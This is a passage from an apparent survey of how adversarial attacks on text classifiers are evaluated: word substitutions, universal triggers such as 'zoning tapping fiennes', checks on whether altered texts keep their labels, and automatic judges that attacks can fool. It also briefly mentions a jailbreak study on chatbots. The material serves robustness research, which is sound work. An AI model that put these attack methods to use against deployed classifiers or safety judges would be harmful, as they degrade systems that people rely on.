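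This bias affects attacks that search separately for each input less, because the researcher wants to measure whether the search can find an altered version of that particular input. But the bias returns if the researcher tries several values for the number of substitutes or the similarity threshold on the test set and reports the most successful one.

Chen and colleagues kept their data separate and show how unreliable the choice of configuration can be. They tested 99 configurations of their attack, which tries to get chatbots to answer harmful requests, on 50 prompts. Accuracy, here the share of responses still judged safe, ranged from 64% to 80%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between configurations. With only 50 prompts, each result has a standard error of about 6.4 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

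Four trained versions of the attacker tied at 68% on the prompts used for selection. On the separate evaluation prompts, they left accuracies ranging from 2% to 22%. Chen and colleagues concluded that the selection score did not reliably rank the attackers, and used a simple configuration without claiming it was the best.

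## Checking that altered texts keep their labels

Attack software counts a success whenever the victim model's prediction changes, even if the correct label has changed too. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a review that places a performance among an actor's "best screen work". If an attacker replaces "best" with "top" and the model now predicts "negative", the model is wrong. If the replacement is "worst", "negative" is the right answer, but the software still records a success.

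For a positive review that the model first classified correctly, there are four possible outcomes:

| Correct label of the altered text | Model's new prediction | Is the model wrong? | Counted as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | No | No |
| Positive | Negative | Yes | Yes |
| Negative | Negative | No | Yes |
| Negative | Positive | Yes | No |

The usual count therefore includes cases where the model's prediction correctly changed with the text's meaning, and omits cases where the meaning changed but the prediction didn't. To identify these cases, someone has to label the altered texts.

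### Four kinds of constraint

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, divide the rules an altered text may have to satisfy into four kinds and illustrate a violation of each using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- Meaning: "a winter's day" changes what the line says.
- Grammar: "Shall I compares thee" is ungrammatical, though the meaning is still clear.
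- Overlap: a version full of misspellings such as "5umm3r's" differs from the original in too many characters, even if a patient reader can decipher it.
- Non-suspicion: "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader may suspect that someone has tampered with it.

The rules that matter depend on the attacker's situation. A plagiarist who wants to get past a detector needs grammatical text. Non-suspicion is irrelevant for a pirated PDF, because the people who download it know that someone has altered it and don't care.

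An altered text only has to keep its correct label to be useful for measuring a classifier's accuracy. Researchers usually require it to keep its meaning because texts with the same meaning nearly always have the same label. One exception is the task of telling Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

Edits that change a text's meaning but keep its label are much more common than the reverse. "A charming comedy" and "a charming thriller" are both positive, for example, but differ in meaning. A study that asks readers for a label will therefore find more valid examples than one that asks whether the meaning stayed the same. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from that difference.

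### What readers think of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and had ten crowd workers compare the original and altered texts side by side. The workers rated the claim that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average had to be at least 4 for the meaning to count as preserved, but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

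Some failures are easy to see. TextFooler changed a description of a film from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Workers asked to identify which sentences a computer had altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, but they mistook 43% of the altered sentences for real ones.

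The wording of the question affects how people rate altered texts. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, but Morris and colleagues point out that people call two sentences similar when the sentences share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning.

Other researchers have confirmed the low ratings. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that, for every attack studied, workers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. Better algorithms may not fix this. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who wrote such substitutions themselves preserved meaning and naturalness no better than the algorithms did, though they needed only a handful of queries.

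### TextFooler with stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then looked for settings that readers would accept. They had workers rate pairs of words and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the vectors of the old and new word, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. Keeping that minimum, they generated examples at five thresholds for the similarity of whole passages and chose 0.98, at which workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also added the grammar checker but left the search unchanged.

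| TextFooler against BERT | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, original settings | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, tightened settings | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning rating, original settings | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | not collected | not collected |
| Meaning rating, tightened settings | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | not collected | not collected |

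The rule about word similarity accounted for most of the drop in the success rate. Removing it raised the rate again, to 69.8% on SNLI and 52.9% on MR. Removing the rule about whole passages raised the rate to about 30% on both datasets, and removing the grammar checker added less than two points.

The fall on SNLI is the second largest but has the weakest support, because all the ratings come from reviews. The 7.2% measures how often TextFooler can get past thresholds suited to reviews. No reader checked whether the SNLI pairs that got past the thresholds had kept their labels, or whether the pairs the thresholds blocked had lost them.

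Even on MR, 10.6% is not the share of TextFooler's successes that were valid, because a strict threshold also rejects changes that readers would accept. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. The original attack succeeded on nine of them and the tightened attack on one. In one attempt where only the original succeeded, it changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film" in a lukewarm review. Most people would probably accept that change, which moved BERT from negative with 99% confidence to positive with 87%.

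### Human filtering and similarity scores

Zhou and colleagues left the attacks unchanged and removed the invalid examples afterwards. Their pilot study covered five attacks, including BAE, PWWS and A2T. BAE hides a word and replaces it with one of BERT's guesses, PWWS uses synonyms from WordNet, and A2T uses neighbours in counter-fitted vectors under four constraints. The table also gives the USE score and BERTScore, two automatic similarity scores out of 100. BERTScore matches the words of one text with those of the other.

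| Attack | Reported success | Success after human filtering | BERTScore | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| Genetic, faster version | 94.3% | 28.8% | 95.3 | 85.8 |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 94.7 | 86.3 |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 95.7 | 86.1 |

Filtering exactly reverses the ranking of the attacks. The attack that looked strongest produced the fewest valid examples, and A2T, which looked weakest, produced the most. The similarity scores don't predict this, since they hardly differ between attacks. BAE even has the highest USE score, although the judges rejected nearly nine in ten of its successes. BAE does so badly because BERT suggests opposites as readily as synonyms.

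The human judges were five of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was about. That is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution, but only an enormous bias could produce a gap of 88 points.

#### A model that scores validity

Zhou and colleagues trained a small language model to score more examples than people could read. They ran TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack against BERT on 15,300 texts from five datasets, about two-fifths of them from SST-2, and got about 13,800 successful attacks. GPT-4 received each original and its altered version, with the changed words marked, and wrote a short analysis followed by a score from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning). Its instructions included a worked example of a score of 1, in which "little enthusiasm" becomes "much enthusiasm".

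They then fine-tuned TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 12,000 of these examples and kept 1,700 for validation. The trained model also writes its explanation before the score. It gave the same score as the human judges 86% of the time and was within one point 99% of the time.

A difference of one point can matter a great deal, however, as the SST-2 results show. The table covers attacks on BERT. In its two middle columns, an attack counts as successful only if the altered text reached the given score.

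| Attack on SST-2 | Reported success | Score of 2 or more | Score of 3 or more | Mean score | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 98.4% | 26.3% | 2.2% | 1.37 | 98.0 |
| TextFooler | 99.5% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 1.97 | 96.3 |
| Genetic, faster version | 80.7% | 53.2% | 19.4% | 2.21 | 96.4 |
| PWWS | 81.7% | 43.0% | 16.7% | 2.02 | 95.9 |
| A2T | 71.5% | 46.2% | 19.9% | 2.27 | 96.8 |

TextFooler's success rate is 52% if a score of 2 counts as valid and 17% if it doesn't. A judge whose scores are nearly always within one point of the right one could therefore still misestimate the success rate by a factor of three. BAE has the lowest success rate under either threshold, and again it has the highest USE score.

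#### Why filtering afterwards understates the danger

An attack stops at the first altered text that changes the prediction. If that text is invalid, filtering afterwards counts the attack as a failure, even though a few more queries might have found a valid one. Zhou and colleagues tested this by putting their scoring model inside the search, so that the attack skipped low-scoring candidates and kept searching. The figures below are averages over four attacks on SST-2, with GPT-4 as the final judge.

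| Rule during the search | Success rate | Success rate after GPT-4 removed invalid texts | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack's own rules | 85.8% | 19.2% | 3.5 |
| USE of at least 0.95 | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8 |
| Validity score of at least 3 | 61.8% | 42.5% | 36.3 |
| Validity score of at least 4 | 41.4% | 33.2% | 57.6 |

Requiring a score of 3 produced more than twice as many valid examples but took ten times as long to run. A strict similarity threshold made the surviving examples about as trustworthy, but it also discarded most of the valid ones. On MR, the same experiment found valid examples for 37.8% of inputs, while Morris and colleagues' tightened attack succeeded on 10.6%. The attacks and the judges differ, but the gap suggests that the single-digit rates under strict thresholds reflect the thresholds more than the model's robustness.

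This experiment used GPT-4 both to train the scoring model and to grade the result, so the two models may make the same mistakes. GPT-4 still rejected almost a third of the examples that had scored at least 3.

### When the label survives and the meaning doesn't

Alzantot and colleagues ran a reader study that seems to contradict all this. They gave 100 of their altered IMDB reviews to 20 volunteers, who labelled each one positive or negative, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label.

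Most of the contradiction disappears when we compare the questions people were asked, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably negative. When the volunteers saw the original and altered reviews together, they rated the difference 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), which is not far from the middle. Morris and colleagues' workers, also judging IMDB reviews, gave the same attack 2.70 out of 5 for keeping the meaning.

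Length also helps a review keep its label. In one altered review, "horrific" replaces "terrible" in describing both the acting and the plot. A reader confused by one odd word in a long review can still rely on the rest, since the attack had to leave at least four-fifths of the words unchanged. But a single adjective may determine the sentiment of a 17-word sentence from SST. The 92.3% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to SST, let alone to SNLI, for which the volunteers labelled no examples.

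*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) supports the result for long reviews with a better design. Five workers labelled each text, and the researchers used the majority label. Accuracy was only 2% lower on altered IMDB reviews than on the originals. This baseline matters because readers also disagree with some labels of unaltered texts.

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) used a similar question in *TCAB* and got far lower figures. They ran twelve attacks and had five workers rate the sentiment of each altered text from 1 to 5. A label counted as kept if the median rating fell on the correct side of 3. Only 50.7% of labels were kept on SST-2 and 52.4% on IMDB. One attack, for example, changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic".

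The method probably explains part of this. A median of exactly 3 counted as a lost label, while Alzantot and colleagues' volunteers had to choose positive or negative. Many SST sentences are only faintly positive or negative even before an attack. Across all six of the study's datasets, which include abusive comments, the share of labels that survived varied only from 61% to 74% between attacks. Several of those attacks only misspell words, for example "amateirish", which should not change the sentiment. If the attacks had caused most of the losses, far more labels should have survived the misspelling attacks than the others.

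Percentages from different reader studies are a poor basis for comparing attacks, because these checks have no standard settings and the rates depend on the instructions, the workers and how lenient they are. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) makes this point about its own results, in which 59% of labels survived the new attack and 50% survived a rival one. Checking all the attacks in a comparison the same way matters most.

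### Why inference labels break more easily

Replacing a word with a near-synonym usually preserves the label in sentiment analysis, but in natural language inference it can change whether one sentence follows from the other. In an example from Jin and colleagues, changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" changed the pair's correct label to neutral.

Similarity scores can't detect the direction of entailment. "Girl" entails "kid" but "kid" doesn't entail "girl", and the similarity score is the same in both directions.

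Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *NatLogAttack*, built an attack that tracks the direction using natural logic, a way of drawing inferences directly from the wording of sentences. Their rules for changing a hypothesis without changing its label are as follows, with examples for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field".

| Label | Safe change to the hypothesis | Keeps the label | Changes the label |
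|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Make it more general | "The dogs are outdoors" → "The animals are outdoors" | → "The puppies are outdoors" |
| Contradiction | Make it more specific | "The dogs are indoors" → "The dogs are indoors on a couch" | → "The dogs are somewhere" |
| Neutral | Make it more specific | "The dogs are chasing a ball" → "The dogs are chasing a red ball" | → "The dogs are moving" |

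Negation reverses the direction, so a more general word makes the sentence more specific. For example, "No animal is asleep" is a stronger claim than "No dog is asleep". The attack uses a parser to detect such contexts and takes its more general and more specific words from WordNet. The rule for neutral pairs can fail, since "The dogs are chasing a ball in the kitchen" follows it but contradicts the premise.

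Zheng and Zhu therefore had at least three crowd workers label each altered pair. An attack counted only if it fooled the model and most of the workers chose the pair's intended label. They call the resulting rate the human-validated attack success rate. On SNLI it was as follows:

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| NatLogAttack | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| TextFooler | 34.5% | 30.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 31.6% | 34.9% |
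| PWWS | 29.9% | 35.5% |
| Particle swarm | 20.5% | 19.2% |
| CLARE, which also uses a language model | 19.9% | 14.7% |

The new attack leads by only about one point on each model. With human validation, TextFooler scores 34.5%, far below the roughly 95% that other researchers had measured without it against BERT on the same dataset. Invalid examples explain only part of this difference, because Zheng and Zhu also let the older attacks edit the premise, where those attacks tend to do worse.

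The older attacks make obvious mistakes. In an example from another inference dataset, the premise is "Betty lives in Berlin" and the hypothesis is "Betty lives in Germany". BERT-Attack changed Betty's location to Prague, and TextFooler replaced "lives" with "dies".

TextFooler's human-validated rate is also nearly five times the 7.2% that Morris and colleagues got on SNLI with tightened thresholds. They required altered texts to keep nearly the same meaning, while Zheng and Zhu's workers only had to confirm the label. The workers' standard is the relevant one for measuring accuracy, and by it about a third of SNLI pairs have a valid adversarial example against BERT. The true share may be higher, since each attack tries only certain kinds of change. Majority votes will also have excluded some valid pairs, since the original SNLI annotators all agreed on only 58% of the pairs they labelled.

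Some labels remain debatable under any checking procedure. When Alzantot and colleagues' attack replaced "runner" with "racer", the entailment seems to have held, because someone who strives for the finish line is presumably racing. If the premise had described a runner in a park, the same substitution would have made the pair neutral. Whether a substitution preserves the label can't be decided from a synonym list alone, because it depends on the premise.

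Zheng and Zhu also tested for a kind of error that ordinary attack software never records. They changed hypotheses so that the correct label changed, then checked whether the model's prediction changed too. For example, "He lied, without hesitation" entails itself. Changing the hypothesis to "He did not lie, without any hesitation" makes the pair a contradiction, but RoBERTa still predicted entailment. When they turned entailed pairs into contradictions, BERT still predicted entailment on a human-validated 37.9% of them, after one query on average.

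### Do inserted words change the label?

Universal triggers add words to a text instead of replacing them, but the added words may also change its correct label. Adding "nobody" reduced accuracy on entailed SNLI pairs to 0.23%, a figure calculated on the assumption that every altered pair is still an entailment.

The trigger changes the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" to "nobody Some men are playing a sport", which has no correct reading. Some people would ignore the stray word and answer "entailment", while others would take the sentence as a clumsy denial and answer "contradiction", as the models did. If half of all readers answered "contradiction", it would be hard to call the models' answer an error.

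Words that don't negate anything provide a partial test of whether accuracy falls only because the meaning has been reversed. Arockiaraj and colleagues found that "sisters", which they had picked at random, lowered accuracy on entailed pairs from 91.0% to 0.6%, and that "mars" lowered it to 0.1%. "Except", which does suggest an exclusion, lowered it to 5.1%. The models are therefore fragile even when the meaning isn't reversed.

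These words can also change the correct label. A reader might decide that "sisters Some men are playing a sport" mentions sisters who aren't in the premise, and choose neutral. The trigger "sad", found by Wallace and colleagues, produces the answer "neutral", which is defensible because the premise seldom includes whether anyone is sad. To settle whether a trigger changes the correct label, readers would have to label the pairs with the trigger, without it, and with a filler word that adds no content.

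Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, tried to prevent label changes in fact checking. Their method searches for trigger words that mislead the fact-checking model but, according to a separate inference model, preserve the original meaning. A language model then generates a well-formed sentence containing the trigger, so that readers don't have to interpret a word inserted without context. This safeguard would be circular on SNLI, because it would rely on an inference model to check the meaning, and words like "nobody" cause errors in inference models.

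On SST, an altered text's correct label may change if the added words express an opinion. A reader might well call a favourable sentence mixed or negative if it begins with "worthless endurance useless", so a classifier that moves towards "negative" is behaving as it was trained to.

Attackers must therefore exclude sentiment words from SST triggers, but a published word list contains only the words its compilers thought of. It may miss words like "soggy," which usually describes weather or food but is negative in a film review.

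### Automatic judges

Having people read thousands of altered texts is expensive. Asthana and colleagues generated 1.5 million successful attacks, while the human-checked benchmark AdvGLUE has about 5,000 examples. Researchers therefore use programs to check whether labels still hold, and many papers report only a similarity score as evidence that the meaning is unchanged, such as the 0.65 that Chen and colleagues report for their attack on SNLI.

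With a program as judge, an attack succeeds if

*f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *S*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ ε

where *S* is the similarity model and ε the threshold. An attacker can meet these two conditions by fooling *f*. The other way is to change the meaning and fool *S*. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls the results of the latter second-order adversarial examples, because the flaw they expose is in the judge. In one SNLI example, the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down". The victim model correctly switched from entailment to contradiction, but the similarity score was high enough for the attack to count as a success.

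To measure how easily this happens, Morris attacked the similarity models directly. His attack replaced at least three words with their opposites and checked whether the similarity score still passed the threshold. He compared how often this attack succeeded with how often an ordinary synonym attack did at the same threshold. He then combined the results over many thresholds into one number, which is 0 for a useless similarity model and higher for a better one. For attacks on BERT, USE scored 0.73 on SNLI and 0.42 on SST-2. BERTScore scored 0.59 and 0.29, and was below USE in all nine comparisons.

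At any given similarity threshold, synonym attacks passed more than twice as often as replacements with opposites. Morris takes this as a sign that most adversarial examples in the literature are genuine. The inference is weak because no one checked that the synonym attacks kept the meaning, and because replacing three words with their opposites is a cruder change than attackers usually make. Replacing only "best" with "worst" lowers the similarity score less and still reverses the label.

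Zhou and colleagues' data support the more pessimistic view, at least for short texts. BERTScore's rank correlation with their validity scores was 0.69 on IMDB but 0.16 on SST-2, where the other similarity measures they tried did little better.

Language models make better judges, partly because they can apply a definition. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tests how rewording a question affects a model's answer. Another language model checks that the original and reworded questions entail each other. This test would reject replacing "dogs" with "puppies", which a similarity score might allow. It is stricter than necessary for SNLI, since the natural-logic rules show that entailment in one direction can be enough to preserve the label.

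Even this language model judge is too slow for searches that try thousands of candidates, so Sharma and colleagues apply a similarity threshold during those searches and use the judge only at the end.

An automatic judge that agrees with people on ordinary texts may not agree with them on attacked ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language-model judges that had matched human raters well in earlier tests fell to near chance on the outputs of attacks, which inflated the attacks' success rates. That study concerned harmful chatbot replies, but any attack that tries many candidates and keeps those the judge approves will collect the judge's mistakes. Sultana and colleagues had the same problem when their checking model accepted short fragments as faithful rewrites.

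A researcher can look for such mistakes in advance. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that gives a judge texts whose correct verdict is known. Some are rewritten to flip the label but keep the topic and structure. Others are paraphrased or changed only in spacing, and a good judge should not change its score for these.

### A checking procedure

The following steps suit an attack on SST or SNLI for which checking every altered text by hand would take too long.

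1. Decide before the attack whether a valid text must keep its label or its full meaning. For a claim about accuracy, the label is enough.
2. Draw a random sample of the successful attacks, with enough from each class to report the classes separately. Mix in unaltered texts and a few whose label someone has deliberately reversed.
3. Give the texts to at least three readers, preferably five, who don't belong to the research team. They should see neither the original nor the model's prediction. On SST, let them answer "unclear". On SNLI, show both sentences and explain that they describe the same photograph, as the original workers assumed.
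4. Take the majority answer, and report how often the readers disagreed. Exclude readers who miss the deliberately reversed labels.
5. If the claim is about meaning, show the original and altered texts together in a separate round, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Don't ask whether the texts are similar.
6. Multiply the attack success rate by the share of sampled successes that kept their label. If an attack succeeds on 90% of inputs and 60 of 100 sampled texts are valid, the validated rate is 54%, with a margin of about 9 points either way.
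7. Compare this with the unaltered texts. If readers reject the official label of 10% of those, the attack is responsible for roughly 30 of the 40 points lost in the sample, and the dataset for the rest.
8. Use an automatic judge for the remaining texts only after comparing it with the readers on this same sample. A judge that took part in the search can't also give the final verdict.
9. Publish the raw and validated rates together, along with the altered texts, so that others can apply a different standard.

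## What an accuracy drop on a single class leaves out

Researchers who test universal triggers usually report accuracy for one class at a time, because each trigger pushes predictions towards one label. When Wallace and colleagues put "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews, accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. They did not report accuracy on negative reviews with the same trigger, so the drop can be interpreted in two very different ways.

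When accuracy drops on positive reviews, the model may have lost the ability to tell good reviews from bad ones, or it may still tell them apart but need much stronger praise before it answers "positive". We can't distinguish these cases from accuracy on positive reviews alone. We also need to know how the model labels negative reviews, because a model that guesses at random will call many of them positive, while one that only needs stronger praise will call few of them positive.

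### The missing half of the SST result

SST-2 has nearly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so overall accuracy is close to the average of the two class accuracies. With the published accuracy of 29.1% on positive reviews, overall accuracy under the trigger could be anywhere from about 14.6%, if the model misclassified every negative review, to about 64.6%, if it classified them all correctly.

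The low end is unlikely. The attacker picked these words because they make "negative" more probable, so accuracy on negative reviews has probably risen above its original 86.6%. If so, overall accuracy is between about 58% and 64.6%, which is poor but much higher than 29.1%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals, has a measure that separates the two readings. Suppose the model gives each review a score and answers "positive" above some threshold. The scores of positive reviews form one bell curve and those of negative reviews another. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

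d′ = z(share of positive reviews called positive) − z(share of negative reviews called positive)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Moving the threshold changes both shares but not d′. Before the attack, the model classified 86.2% of positive reviews and 13.4% of negative reviews as positive, which gives d′ = 1.09 + 1.11 = 2.20.

With the trigger, the first term becomes z(0.291) = −0.55. The second term depends on the unpublished number, so every row of this table except the first is hypothetical.

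| Case | Accuracy on positives | Accuracy on negatives | d′ | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack (measured) | 86.2% | 86.6% | 2.20 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Hypothetical: negatives fall | 29.1% | 70.9% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Hypothetical: negatives stay the same | 29.1% | 86.6% | 0.56 | 57.9% | 61.0% |
| Hypothetical: negatives rise | 29.1% | 99.0% | 1.78 | 64.1% | 81.3% |
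| Hypothetical: only the threshold moves | 29.1% | 99.7% | 2.20 | 64.4% | 86.4% |

The last column gives the highest accuracy the model could reach if someone adjusted the threshold for texts with the trigger. If accuracy on negatives stayed at 86.6%, the model would have lost most of its ability to separate the classes, and no threshold would get it above 61%. If accuracy on negatives rose to 99%, the model would have kept most of that ability.

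Overall accuracy differs by only six points between those two cases, so it also distinguishes them poorly. But d′ assumes that the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and it changes quickly when accuracy on a class is near 100%. An accuracy of 98% on negatives would give a d′ of 1.50, and 99.5% would give 2.03. A researcher who has the model's probabilities can avoid both problems by measuring how often a random positive review gets a higher score than a random negative one when both carry the trigger.

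### Results by class on SNLI

Wallace and colleagues published more on SNLI, where they listed five trigger words for each true class and tested them on three models. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points, averaged over the five words.

| True class | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Decomposable attention with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
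| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

The models' accuracy falls to near zero on entailed pairs. They lose most of their accuracy on neutral pairs and between 8 and 19 points on contradictions. A model that tended to predict "contradiction" whenever something looked odd would give the same results, so these drops don't show that the models understand contradiction robustly and entailment hardly at all.

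The word "nobody" comes closest to settling this, because it is on the lists for both entailment and neutral. With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, decomposable attention labelled 99.4% of entailed pairs and 91.5% of neutral pairs contradictions. (The appendix reporting these predictions seems to have two columns swapped for neutral pairs, since it puts the model's 79.7% accuracy on them under "entailment".) The appendix gives no result for contradictions with "nobody" in front. Even if the model got all of them right, its accuracy over three equal classes would be 36.2%, only slightly better than answering "contradiction" every time. The trigger therefore pushes the model towards answering "contradiction" for nearly every pair, and high accuracy on contradictions would be a by-product of that.

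### Why contradictions resist

Wallace and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. One is that triggers work by imitating SNLI's annotation artifacts. The other is that models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words, and a fixed trigger can't create that repetition for every pair.

The artifact explanation accounts well for the collapse in entailment accuracy. The listed contradiction words all rank in the top 3% of SNLI's vocabulary by association with that label. The words that push towards entailment are more mixed. "Near" and "objects" rank in the top 1%, but "conspicuous" and "environments" are in the bottom third, so the search seems to have found fewer good clues for entailment.

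The strength of an artifact word doesn't fully explain why accuracy falls less on contradictions. Neutral also has strong artifact words, including "joyously". When Arockiaraj and colleagues added "joyously" to pairs from two classes, accuracy on entailed pairs fell almost to zero, but accuracy on contradictions fell only from 79.5% to 59.5%. The word is equally strong in both tests, so the difference must come from the pairs it was added to.

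Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, provide a way to test the overlap explanation. They trained BERT on MultiNLI and ran it on all of SNLI, sorting the pairs by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. They merged neutral and contradiction into one "not entailed" class.

| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on other pairs |
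|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The model has a strong bias towards "entailment" only when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Adding a trigger word that isn't in the premise makes this overlap incomplete. An eight-word hypothesis, for example, becomes a nine-word one with 89% overlap. This fits the finding that triggers seldom turn other labels into entailment.

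Overlap explains the size of the effect much less well. BERT still got more than half of the entailed pairs right in the group where it did worst, while one-word triggers cut the older models' accuracy to about 1% or less. A single word also changes overlap very little in most pairs. The comparison is rough because the models and their training data differ, but overlap alone seems far too weak to cause such a large drop. It also can't explain why "joyously" fails to turn contradictions into neutral pairs, since high overlap favours neither label.

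The resistance also depends on the length of the trigger. Song and colleagues used eight words instead of one and reduced ESIM's accuracy on contradictions from 79.8% to 23.0% with the original search, and to 26.8% with their more natural triggers. The first of these triggers contains "near" twice and "objects" once, both strong entailment words. The weak effects of several words may therefore add up to a drop that no single word can cause. But eight extra words double the length of a typical hypothesis, and no one checked whether readers would still call the altered pairs contradictions.

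Attacks that edit each pair separately can change predictions to entailment much more easily. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) searched for small changes among misspellings, WordNet synonyms and words with similar BERT representations. On SNLI, the target label was entailment for neutral and contradictory pairs, and contradiction for entailed pairs. With full access to BERT, the attack produced the target label on 72.6% of pairs and some wrong label on 92.6%. If the three classes were equally common, at least about 59% of the neutral and contradictory pairs must have changed to entailment, even if the attack succeeded on every entailed pair. This suggests that contradictions are more robust to a fixed word than to attacks in general.

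### ELECTRA's prediction table

In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) set out to explain the same pattern in a newer model. They trained ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI. They found trigger words using ESIM and tested them on ELECTRA, so their results measure how well the triggers transfer. For comparison, they tested words drawn at random from SNLI's vocabulary. Each test set had 1,000 pairs sampled across the three classes.

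Their results include the full distribution of predictions:

| True class | Words added | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | **90.2%** | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Entailment | random | **71.2%** | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Entailment | chosen | **25.8%** | 32.9% | 41.3% |
| Neutral | none | 7.3% | **86.7%** | 6.0% |
| Neutral | random | 6.0% | **84.0%** | 10.1% |
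| Neutral | chosen | 0.6% | **25.8%** | 73.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 1.3% | 7.6% | **91.1%** |
| Contradiction | random | 1.4% | 7.0% | **91.6%** |
| Contradiction | chosen | 0.6% | 15.8% | **83.6%** |

On entailment pairs, accuracy fell by 64 points with words chosen as triggers and by 19 points with random words. Random words lowered accuracy by only three points on neutral pairs and had no effect on contradictions. Compared with random words, the chosen triggers lowered accuracy by 45 points on entailment and 58 on neutral. Entailment therefore looks like the weakest class when the baseline is unaltered text, but the choice of trigger had a larger effect on neutral pairs.

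Entailment is probably sensitive to any stray word because it is the most demanding label, requiring everything in the hypothesis to follow from the premise. Most of the entailed pairs whose predicted label changed under random words became neutral. Some readers would also choose neutral for these pairs, so part of the 19-point drop may not reflect errors.

Verma and Agarwal attribute the contradiction class's resistance to its own artifact words. Adding "joyously" to the front of a hypothesis doesn't remove clues such as "nobody" or "sleeping", so the trigger works only on contradictions that lack such words. As evidence, they count 312 occurrences of the five words most strongly correlated with contradiction, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment.

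These counts are too small to support the idea, though it is plausible. SNLI's validation set has about 3,300 contradictions. Even if all 312 occurrences were in that set and in different sentences, they would cover fewer than one contradiction in ten, and the model still got 84% of contradictions right. Weaker clues may cover many more contradictions. A direct test would divide the contradictions by whether a hypothesis-only model gets them right and compare how many in each group change label. If Verma and Agarwal are correct, most of the changes should be in the group that the hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

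### Averages that describe no single attack

The three accuracies with chosen words average 45.1%, but the words added to each pair depended on its correct label. Verma and Agarwal give "nobody" and "no" as examples for entailed pairs, "cats" and "cat" for neutral ones, and "joyously" and "celebrating" for contradictions. Reproducing the 45.1% would require looking up each pair's correct label before choosing a word, so the average is misleading as a measure of ELECTRA's accuracy under attack.

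Averaging the accuracy on each class can be misleading when each class is attacked with a different trigger. In an extreme case, one trigger makes a two-class model always predict "negative" and another makes it always predict "positive". If we add the first to positive reviews and the second to negative ones, average accuracy is 0%. But if we add either trigger to all reviews, average accuracy is 50%, because the model still classifies every review in one class correctly.

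The SST results have the same structure. Averaging the 29.1% accuracy under "zoning tapping fiennes" and the 23.6% under "comedy comedy blutarsky" gives 26.4%, which looks much worse than guessing. If, again hypothetically, each trigger also raised accuracy on the other class to 99%, overall accuracy would be 64% with the first trigger and 61% with the second.

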